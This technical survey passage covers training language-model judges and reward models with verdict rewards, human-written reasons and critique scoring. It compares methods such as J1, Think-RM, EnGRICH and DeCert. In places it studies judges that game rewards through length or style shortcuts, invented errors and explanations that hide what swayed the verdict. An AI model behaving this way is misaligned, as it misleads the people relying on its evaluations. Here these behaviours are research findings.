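Verdict rewards require pairs with a known better answer. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 such pairs without human preference labels. For 17,000 WildChat requests, they followed *Self-Taught Evaluators* and produced the worse answer by having a model respond to an altered version of the request. For 5,000 MATH problems, the worse answer was a solution that did not reach the known result. Because the better answer in each pair is known, a verdict can be marked right or wrong even when the request, such as one for a story, has no correct answer.

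*J1: Incentivizing Thinking in LLM-as-a-Judge via Reinforcement Learning* trained two Llama models as judges with GRPO. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench and from 69.5% to 82.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. On PPE, which combines human preferences with pairs of right and wrong answers, it improved from 65.8% to 69.6%.

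An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same data with two rounds of DPO. It scored 93.8% on RewardBench, 82.1% on RM-Bench and 67.9% on PPE, so most of the improvement didn't depend on GRPO. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model with no special training as a judge, still scored higher than J1 on PPE's right-or-wrong questions (76.5% against 72.9%).

Small differences between versions of J1 may be noise. Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to one version. Under standard GRPO, this should change nothing as long as every verdict is readable, but the 8-billion-parameter judge's score on FollowBenchEval, a test with 205 pairs, fell from 48.3% to 42.0%.

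As in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a judge can get the WildChat pairs right just by noticing which answer is off topic.

### Judging pairs or single answers

J1 is normally given both answers at once, so their order can affect its verdict (position bias). Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. In one version, they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders.

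For the smaller judge, this stricter reward reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses from 36.8% to 28.7% on PPE's right-or-wrong questions. The share it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but the share it got wrong in both also rose, from about 24% to 27%. Its accuracy in a single order barely changed, so the reward mainly made the judge more consistent.

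They also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores each answer separately and receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. The order of the answers can't affect this judge, but it can give both the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%.

The pairwise judge scores much lower, at 39.1%, but the comparison is uneven because a pairwise verdict that changes with the order of the answers is effectively a tie too. If ties and changed verdicts both count as half, the pairwise judge scores 57.5% and the single-answer judge 58.5%. At 70 billion parameters, both score about 72%. A developer can therefore choose between them on practical grounds, such as cost.

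### Self-written criteria and repeated votes

A judge for general requests also has to decide what counts as a good answer. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own principles for each request, critique the answers against them, and score each answer from 1 to 10.

Writing principles doesn't help automatically. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o scored 76.1% on hard chat questions without principles and 75.9% with its own. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores, it reached 77.8%. They therefore trained the judge to write better ones, starting from Gemma-2-27B, a Google model:

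1. The model imitated sampled judgments with the right verdict. The researchers dropped questions that it always got right, because these were too easy.
2. GRPO gave a reward of 1 when the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise. When there was only one answer, its score had to match the known label.

Without principles, the judge's average over four test scores fell from 69.9 to 67.5. The first stage mattered less, since GRPO without it still raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7.

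To use more computation on each question, the researchers sampled several judgments, shuffled the answers each time, and added up the scores. They also trained a scalar model to predict whether a judgment's verdict is correct. When they used this model, they added only the scores from the top-rated half of the judgments.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, comparable training data | 68.6 |
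| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment, most likely tokens | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one random judgment | 67.9 |
| 8 votes | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 71.0 |
| 8 votes, weak judgments removed | 72.0 |
| 32 votes, weak judgments removed | 72.8 |

Voting looks more valuable when the comparison is with one random judgment. Compared with a single judgment made of the most likely tokens, 32 votes add only 1.1 points. Removing weak judgments from eight votes worked better than taking 32 votes without removing any. (The scalar model that does this has the same 27 billion parameters as the judge, so it is small only in what it outputs.)

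This rater learns from known labels, unlike the meta-judge in meta-rewarding, so it can catch mistakes that the judge makes repeatedly. But the labels cover only the judge's verdicts, not its critiques.

Voting brought similar gains for other judges. The larger J1 model gained 0.8 points on PPE from 32 votes, and the smaller gained 1.5. Mahan and colleagues' judges gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points from the same number. A developer labeling millions of answers may prefer to use the extra computation on a better judge.

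### Short or long reasoning

Two groups drew opposite conclusions about how much a judge should write. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) first taught its judge the format with only 707 examples, chosen for difficulty and variety. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the judgments, each with long reasoning followed by a short explanation. The researchers deleted the reasoning and trained the judge on the explanation.

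They then applied GRPO using the human-labeled pairs in HelpSteer2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 84.1% on RewardBench when it started from the short explanations, 78.7% when it started from the full reasoning, and 80.8% with no initial examples. A DPO version reached 83.2%. For that version, a second model wrote critiques to fit the opposite of the judge's verdict, so that each example had both a correct and an incorrect judgment.

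In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept long reasoning. They had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judge each HelpSteer2 pair ten times, and chose the longest judgment with the right verdict. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 6,000 of these judgments, then trained it further using GRPO with groups of eight.

On RM-Bench, this judge scored 75.1% with one judgment of about 1,800 tokens. A judge trained on QwQ's short critiques scored 68.6% by voting over 16 judgments, which took about 6,300 tokens in total. Long reasoning helped most with math, where the gap was nearly 12 points, and helped little with code, where the gap was 1.4 points. Accuracy fell on every test when training started from the shortest correct judgments instead of the longest.

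GRPO shortened the average judgment on RM-Bench from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800 with almost no change in accuracy. It also raised accuracy on new HelpSteer2 pairs from 74.9% to 81.5%.

The number of initial examples may explain part of the disagreement. A few hundred long judgments may be too few to teach a model to reason at length, and Huang and colleagues compared short and long versions only on RewardBench, which requires less detailed checking than RM-Bench. The results for small judges trained with GRPO are otherwise fairly close:

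| Judge | Starting model | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 22,000 | 69.5% to 85.7% | 54.0% to 73.4% |
| Think-RM | Llama-3.1-8B | 6,000 | 71.0% to 86.4% | 63.8% to 75.1% |
| Think-J | Llama-3-8B | 9,800 | 68.8% to 84.1% | – |

J1's judgments settled at around 500 tokens during training, less than a third of the length of Think-RM's on RM-Bench. J1 and Think-RM started from the same model, but the two groups' measurements of its RM-Bench accuracy before training differed by almost ten points. They must have run the test differently, so the final gap of 1.7 points between J1 and Think-RM is weak evidence about the value of longer reasoning.

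Larger models benefit too. Think-J based on Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 86.5% to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 68.3% to 79.8% on RM-Bench.

### Where other training methods do better

A judge trained on verdicts doesn't always beat a scalar model. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of pairs, covering helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and math. Judges trained with GRPO did substantially worse than Bradley-Terry scalar models. They had no initial training in the format, which may have hurt them, but RM-R1, a published judge with such training, reached only 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness and 52.2% on instruction following.

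Feng and colleagues mostly tested on pairs like those in training, where Mahan and colleagues' scalar models also did well. This similarity can't fully explain when scalar models do well, because Think-RM beat a scalar model by six points on held-out pairs from its own training dataset, and DeepSeek's scalar model scored 66.7% on PPE's right-or-wrong questions, compared with 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM. A developer with preference labels should therefore also train a scalar model and compare the two on the intended task.

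Feng and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. Their judge critiques one answer, and a follow-up question asks whether the answer is good. If $p_i$ is the probability of "Yes" after critique $i$, and there are $n$ critiques of the better answer, each one's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j} - \frac{1}{n}$$

For the better answer, four critiques with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 get advantages of 0.20, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.20. For the worse answer the signs reverse, and pairs that the judge ranks wrongly get more weight. This judge beat both the GRPO judges and the scalar models, with gains of up to 9.1 points in math. The reward still measures only how far a critique moves the judge toward the right label, so a persuasive but false critique can get a higher reward than a cautious, accurate one.

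Imitation can also work when there is enough data. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used no verdict rewards in *GRAM-R²*. They trained one model on about 40,500 examples to explain a given preference label, then had it write explanations for a million labeled pairs. They trained a judge to imitate these explanations. In each of three further rounds, the judge labeled 500,000 new pairs, the researchers dropped uncertain labels, and the first model explained the rest.

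The 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 76.0% for a scalar model and 79.2% for an ordinary generative reward model trained on the same labeled pairs. Its training also used 1.5 million unlabeled pairs, so the gain doesn't come from the training method alone.

Wang and colleagues chose among several explanations by favoring those that were likely given the pair and its label but unlikely without them. This removes generic praise that would fit any answer, but it doesn't remove false explanations. Because the model is given the label before it writes, it will also write justifications for wrong labels.

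### What a verdict reward leaves out

GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage. Suppose one of the five correct judgments in the streaming example calculates that two services at $8 each cost $16, while another picks the $34 solution because it is shorter. Every token in both judgments gets an advantage of 0.77. If one of the three wrong judgments also calculates the $16 but names the wrong solution at the end, all its tokens get −1.29, including those in the sentence that identifies the error.

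A verdict reward can also favor a bad rule that usually gives the right verdict. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer will get more reward than one that checks the content carefully and is right 70% of the time.

A more detailed reward can create new shortcuts. Huang and colleagues had the judge score both answers and based part of its reward on the gap between the scores. The judge began giving more extreme scores, and the Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.1% to 81.3%.

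### Using written feedback to direct credit

People who label preferences often write a sentence or two explaining their choice, but a reward based only on the verdict doesn't use these explanations. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the explanations to give different parts of a judgment different training signals. They argue that this matters most for subjective requests, where the verdict depends on which criteria the judge applies.

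The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the request and the two answers and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it also sees the person's reason, and it predicts each next token of the student's judgment. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

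Here $s_t$ is the student's input and everything it has written before position $t$, $z$ is the person's reason, and $T$ is the length of the judgment. A word that names a criterion gets a strong signal if the reason changes the prediction at that position, and words whose predictions are unaffected get almost none. In a sample of 102 judgments, the words that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the total loss.

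The reason can make the teacher's prediction more or less certain than the student's. In one example, a person had called an explanation "difficult to read", and the teacher put nearly all its probability on "Readability" as the next criterion. In another, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 83% for a story, but the person had stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

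The researchers measured this as the student's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) minus the teacher's. They dropped the 70% of positions where the difference was highest and trained on the rest. They argue that a very certain teacher encourages the student to memorize one word, while a less certain one shows it several suitable criteria.

They compared the method with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The judge was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters:

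| Training | Average, two benchmarks | Chat | Factuality | Math (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward (Dr. GRPO) | 80.3% | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% |
| Written reasons, all positions | 80.2% | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% |
| Written reasons, selected positions | 82.5% | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% |

Written reasons helped with chat and factuality but hurt on this math test, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply. Without position selection, the gains and losses canceled out. Training on a random 30% of positions gave an average of 79.6%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using fewer positions.

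The size of the gain is less certain. Dropping 30% of the positions gave an average of 80.6% and dropping 50% gave 80.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from dropping 70%. The researchers also compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main result. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1% with verdict rewards and 79.0% with selected positions.

Longer feedback did not work better. The smaller judge averaged 77.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote detailed rubrics for the same pairs, with nearly eight times as much text as the human reasons. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rubrics included criteria that had little to do with the person's choice. Vague human reasons are a similar problem, since "B is better overall" gives the teacher no criterion to pass on.

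## Checking the reasons behind a correct verdict

Researchers can also use human-written explanations to check whether a judge reached the right verdict for the right reasons. In HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, experts compared pairs of answers and explained their judgments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these explanations to test 19 models as judges in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

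### Matching a judge's reasons with human ones

Wang and colleagues sampled 250 pairs from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual requests. The test then worked as follows:

1. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into single points and removed repetition and vague opinions. The researchers kept the pairs with three to seven points.
2. The judge listed its five most important reasons and then gave its verdict.
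3. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, compared every human point with every reason from the judge and scored each match from 0 to 1. A reason too general to locate the problem got 0.
4. A program chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total, so that one broad reason couldn't get credit for several points.

The resulting measure is called *rationale consistency*:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

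where $S_k$ is the best total for pair $k$, $|H_k|$ is the number of human points, and $N$ is the number of pairs. It measures how many of the expert's points the judge found. A false reason costs the judge nothing except one of its five places, and a judge can't score above 5/7 when the expert made seven points.

In one example, a user asks for ads for "Tips", about playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A gives four slogans with hashtags, and answer B gives three that all name Tips. The expert preferred B. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, did too:

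| Expert's point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

Both models would get full marks on a test that scored only their verdicts, but o3 found three of the four points and o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels, and a heading that describes the ads as under 100 characters. It criticized A for not mentioning a character count, although the actual problem is that three of A's four ads are too long.

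Over the whole test, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but different rationale consistency. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of Qwen3 Plus. The models also ranked in much the same order on 207 creative-writing pairs with reasons from different people (a rank correlation of 0.85).

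Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment". Researchers usually reserve that term for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. A judge that rewards emoji is relying on a shortcut, and this experiment doesn't test for hidden goals.

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

To train a judge on its reasons, Wang and colleagues multiplied two rewards:

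$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}, \qquad R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. In the second formula, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match.

Suppose the expert made four points and the judge found three of them. If those are the judge's first three reasons, $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If two irrelevant reasons come first, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The judge therefore has to put the main reasons first to score well, although false reasons at the end of the list still do not lower the score.

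When every judgment in a GRPO group has the right verdict, a verdict reward provides no training signal, but the combined reward is still higher for judgments with better reasons.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3 with each reward. They tested them on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and code:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
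|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training with the combined reward raised the match with human reasons from 25% to 37%, while outcome-only training lowered it to 21%. Most of this gain was specific to HelpSteer3. On the creative-writing pairs, the combined reward raised the match only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while outcome-only training lowered it to 16.8%.

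The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with outcome-only training, but fell to almost zero with the combined reward. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

They then used the larger judges to train policies and tested these on Arena Hard v2. The policy whose judge had trained on the combined reward scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the policy whose judge had trained on verdicts alone. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers suggest that creative requests benefited more because they often contain requirements, such as strict word limits, that a careless judge doesn't check.

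Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a clearer example of how a judge's reasons can affect a policy. They trained one policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B, a published generative reward model. The two judges had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%, respectively). The measured reward rose for both policies, but the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

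To check a judge's reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference critique for each pair, using human reviews for HelpSteer3 and only the label for other datasets. Gemini then picked out the decisive points and checked whether the judge's critique contained them. The researchers call a correct verdict *spurious correctness* when the critique lacks those points.

Their training method, R-Align, gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the critique passes this check. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper open model, ran the check during training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, along with the average score on eight tests for a policy trained with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

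| Judge's training | Right verdict | Right verdict and reasons | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Verdict only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training made this judge slightly more accurate, but the judge reached the right verdict for the right reasons less often. With Qwen3-8B, however, the training barely changed the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3, which went from 45.8% to 44.6%.

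Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, the policy's average correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often the judge got both the verdict and the reasons right, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with verdict accuracy. They tested only a handful of judges, most of them based on the same two Qwen3 models. The judges' verdict accuracies on HelpSteer3 were also within a few points of each other, which makes a strong correlation with accuracy harder to detect.

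### Extending a small number of human critiques

Most preference data contains no written reasons. *RM-NLHF*, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trains a second model to compensate for their absence.

The paper reports that models very rarely reached the right answer to math problems by invalid reasoning. On pairs from HelpSteer3, however, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. The difference probably arises because a math problem has many possible answers and a comparison has only two. The rates also depend on how strict the check is. Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on HelpSteer3 at 12%.

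In RM-NLHF, a language model extracts the main arguments from the human's critique and the judge's, and measures how much they overlap. A wrong verdict earns a reward of 0 and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the overlap is high enough. For pairs without a human critique, a scalar model called MetaRM predicts the bonus. The researchers keep training MetaRM alongside the judge because it otherwise becomes less accurate as the judge's critiques change.

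Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques, and rewarding just the verdict on the rest, worked worse than giving no bonus. The paper attributes this to inconsistent rewards.

The critique reward raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper lists the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the average of its seven scores.) A policy trained with this judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with an outcome-only judge and lost 39%. Its answers were shorter, so length bias is unlikely to explain the result.

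A small test shows why RM-NLHF relies on human critiques. Without seeing a human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound in 73% of 49 cases. When it compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique, its accuracy rose to 92%. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 49% to 86%.

*EnGRICH* keeps more of the detail in human critiques. From 12,000 of them, a rubric generator learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A checker then marks each point in the judge's critique as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of each, the critique's score is

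$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

With three points matched and one missing, $q$ is 6/7 = 0.86. If the judge gets the fourth point wrong instead of leaving it out, $q$ falls to 6/8 = 0.75. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to $q$, and an incorrect verdict earns 0.

The rubric generator is trained further on 48,000 pairs that have only preference labels. It writes rubrics for these pairs and is rewarded when a rubric scores critiques with correct verdicts above critiques with wrong ones.

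EnGRICH also uses the rubric when all of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, which would leave GRPO with no training signal. The judge gets one of its critiques back, with the rubric and the marks but without the right verdict, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, the new judgment replaces the old one in the group.

The paper compares several training methods using the same starting models. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests:

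| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict only (GRPO) | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Neither of the two earlier methods clearly beat outcome-only training here. The comparison may be unfair to Wang and colleagues' method, which could use only the 12,000 pairs with human reasons, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. But RM-NLHF also used all the pairs, and it scored within half a point of outcome-only training, slightly higher with Qwen3-4B and slightly lower with Gemma3-12B.

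EnGRICH's lead comes only partly from human critiques. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, produced the reference rubrics and the marks that the generator and checker first learned from. The lead also depends on the rubric generator's later training. When the researchers stopped training the generator before the judge's training began, the average for Gemma3-12B fell to 66.7%, below the outcome-only result.

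The evidence that EnGRICH improves critiques is clearer. When Gemma3-12B reached a correct verdict, its critique was unreliable 17% of the time with the full method and 26% of the time without the critique reward.

### Scoring reasons without a reference

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) present *DeCert*, a method for evaluating critiques without reference critiques. It treats a critique as an argument for its verdict and scores it in three ways.

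*Soundness* measures whether the claims are valid. A program splits the critique into claims and records which ones depend on others. A model then checks whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether the claim follows from earlier ones. A claim can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. In the streaming problem, for example, a correct subtraction would get little credit if it used an invented price.

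*Coverage* measures whether the critique addresses the important issues. A language model reads the request and both answers, but not the critique, and lists up to six important issues. The coverage score is the share of these issues that the critique's valid claims address, weighted by importance.

*Decision support* measures whether the valid claims are enough to justify the verdict. For code and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a critique shows only that answer A is more correct. Answer B might still be better on everything else, so A's worst-case lead is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. DeCert rescales this lead to run from 0 to 1, which gives a score of 0.40. If the critique also shows that A follows the instructions better, the worst-case lead becomes 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the score rises to 0.65.

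The overall score is the cube root of the product of the soundness, coverage and decision support scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.66, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

For each training pair, Sun and colleagues sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When some verdicts were wrong, they paired the best judgment with the worst. When all eight were right, they paired the highest-scoring critique with the lowest-scoring one if the gap between their scores was large enough. They then trained the judge with DPO on about 8,000 of these pairs, about 3,000 of which came from the all-correct groups.

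The researchers compared DeCert with training on the same data using only the correctness of the verdicts:

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdict only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |

These JudgeBench scores aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. GRAM-R² gets 81.0% in their paper and 43.7% in this one.

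DeCert also improved the match with human reasons, although it never trained on them. On the measure Wang and colleagues use in their reasons reward, the match rose from 0.21 before training to 0.26, but only to 0.22 without the all-correct pairs. This is useful evidence because DeCert does not train on this measure.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on language models to find the important issues. If the issue finder overlooks an error, a critique that also misses it loses no coverage. In RM-NLHF's small test, models often misjudged critiques without a reference. DeCert gives models narrower questions, which may make the task easier.

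Another way to do without human reasons is to train a judge on the criteria it uses. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, build a tree in which each path is a line of reasoning based on model-written criteria. Reinforcement learning can train on each path separately, with rewards from fixed rules and extra computation. They report significant improvements on several tests of human preferences.

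### The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2

In mathematics, a judge's reasons are easier to check, because an error that it reports in a proof either exists or doesn't. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that summarizes the problems in a proof and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. For a sample of proofs that mathematicians had already scored, the verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the mathematicians'.

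Under this scheme, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets the full reward even if it based that score on an error it invented.

Shao and colleagues closed it with a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated the quality of a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning trained the meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The verifier's reward then became

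$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

A right score based on an invented error now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0.

With this reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and rated the analyses, so some of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. New ratings from the mathematicians would be stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

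Unlike the meta-judge in meta-rewarding, the meta-verifier learned from experts, and it became reliable enough to help label new proofs. The verifier writes many analyses of a proof, and the meta-verifier checks each reported problem several times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a valid problem, the proof gets a 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

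This works partly because checking a reported error is easier than finding one. It can't recover an error that every analysis missed.

### When a valid reason differs from the human one

Several of these methods penalize a judge for giving a good reason that the reference doesn't contain. This could easily happen with the ads, because the user's "count limit 100" doesn't specify characters or words. The expert assumed characters, but answer A has only about 65 words, so it meets the limit if the user meant words. It also isn't certain that "Tips" is the name of a product.

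Sun and colleagues make the general objection that a valid critique can differ from the reference, and that one resembling the reference can still rely on unsupported claims.

Lai and colleagues accept the objection in theory but doubt it matters much in practice, because strong models rarely fail their check. When GPT-5 with long reasoning gave a correct verdict, its reasons failed the check 3.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and 11.7% of the time on HelpSteer3. If many different reasons were equally valid, strong models should fail more often.

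That reply is only partly convincing. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and did the checking, so the low failure rate may show only that strong language models reason alike. Wang and colleagues used human reasons as the reference and found that the best models matched only about 40% of the points. Both results can be right because Lai and colleagues look for the decisive points, while Wang and colleagues count all of them, and a judge may find the main reason but differ from the expert on the smaller ones.

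A rationale consistency of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are bad. Comparing judges on the same pairs is more informative, because an expert's unusual reading affects all the judges. The gap between o3 and o3-mini would be hard to explain as a difference of opinion, since o3-mini's reasons in the example were about emoji and labels.

How the rewards are combined also affects how much harm the problem does in training. If they are multiplied, a correct verdict with valid reasons that aren't in the reference gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong verdict. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH add a bonus instead, so the same judgment still gets 1.

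### Whether the critique caused the verdict

A judge could also choose an answer for a bad reason and then write a good critique to support its choice. To test for this, researchers add irrelevant information that changes the verdict and check whether the critique mentions it.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing. They attached made-up labels to the answers, such as dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped them. Swapping the dates on the factual pairs changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the change was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations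 on the factual pairs, and its choices still moved by 32 points. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that labels changed verdicts without appearing in the explanations.

These results are less relevant to generative reward models than they look. The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* had to choose before explaining, so their explanations could not have influenced their choices.

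Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that irrelevant labels can change a judge's explanations as well as its rankings. They showed judges pairs of summaries with true, swapped or meaningless labels, or with none. The labels had less effect when the judge first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries using only those notes. They tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals.

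*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that when a judge writes its critique first, it has already committed to a position by the time it gives its verdict. The critique causes the verdict in this narrow sense, but the judge may have settled on a side before writing the critique.

Some evidence suggests that models can reach a decision before writing the reasoning for it, although this evidence doesn't come from judges. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that reason about whether to use a tool. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the model's internal activity, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

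*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether a judge's reasoning affects its verdict. The judge is a generative reward model that reasons in compressed internal states instead of words. The researchers changed one criterion in the rubric, recorded the resulting reasoning, and inserted it into a judgment that still had the original rubric in its prompt. Across 398 pairs, the judge's preference moved toward the answer that the changed criterion favored. The reasoning therefore affected the verdict, but the same may not be true of written critiques.

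Sun and colleagues tested whether critiques depend on the answers they describe. They made a small edit that changed an important issue in one answer, then checked whether the critique changed to match. DeCert raised the share of matching critiques from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the critiques reflect how the model actually decides.

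For training a policy, the cause of the verdict matters more than the quality of the critique. If a judge picks an answer because it is longer and then writes sound reasons for the choice, the policy will still learn to write longer answers. A developer should therefore also test whether the verdict stays the same when an irrelevant feature changes, such as a label or the order of the answers, and whether it changes when an edit removes the error that the critique gave as its main reason. With DeCert, 81.4% of Qwen3-8B's verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, up from 67.9%.

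## Using a judge's scores to train another model

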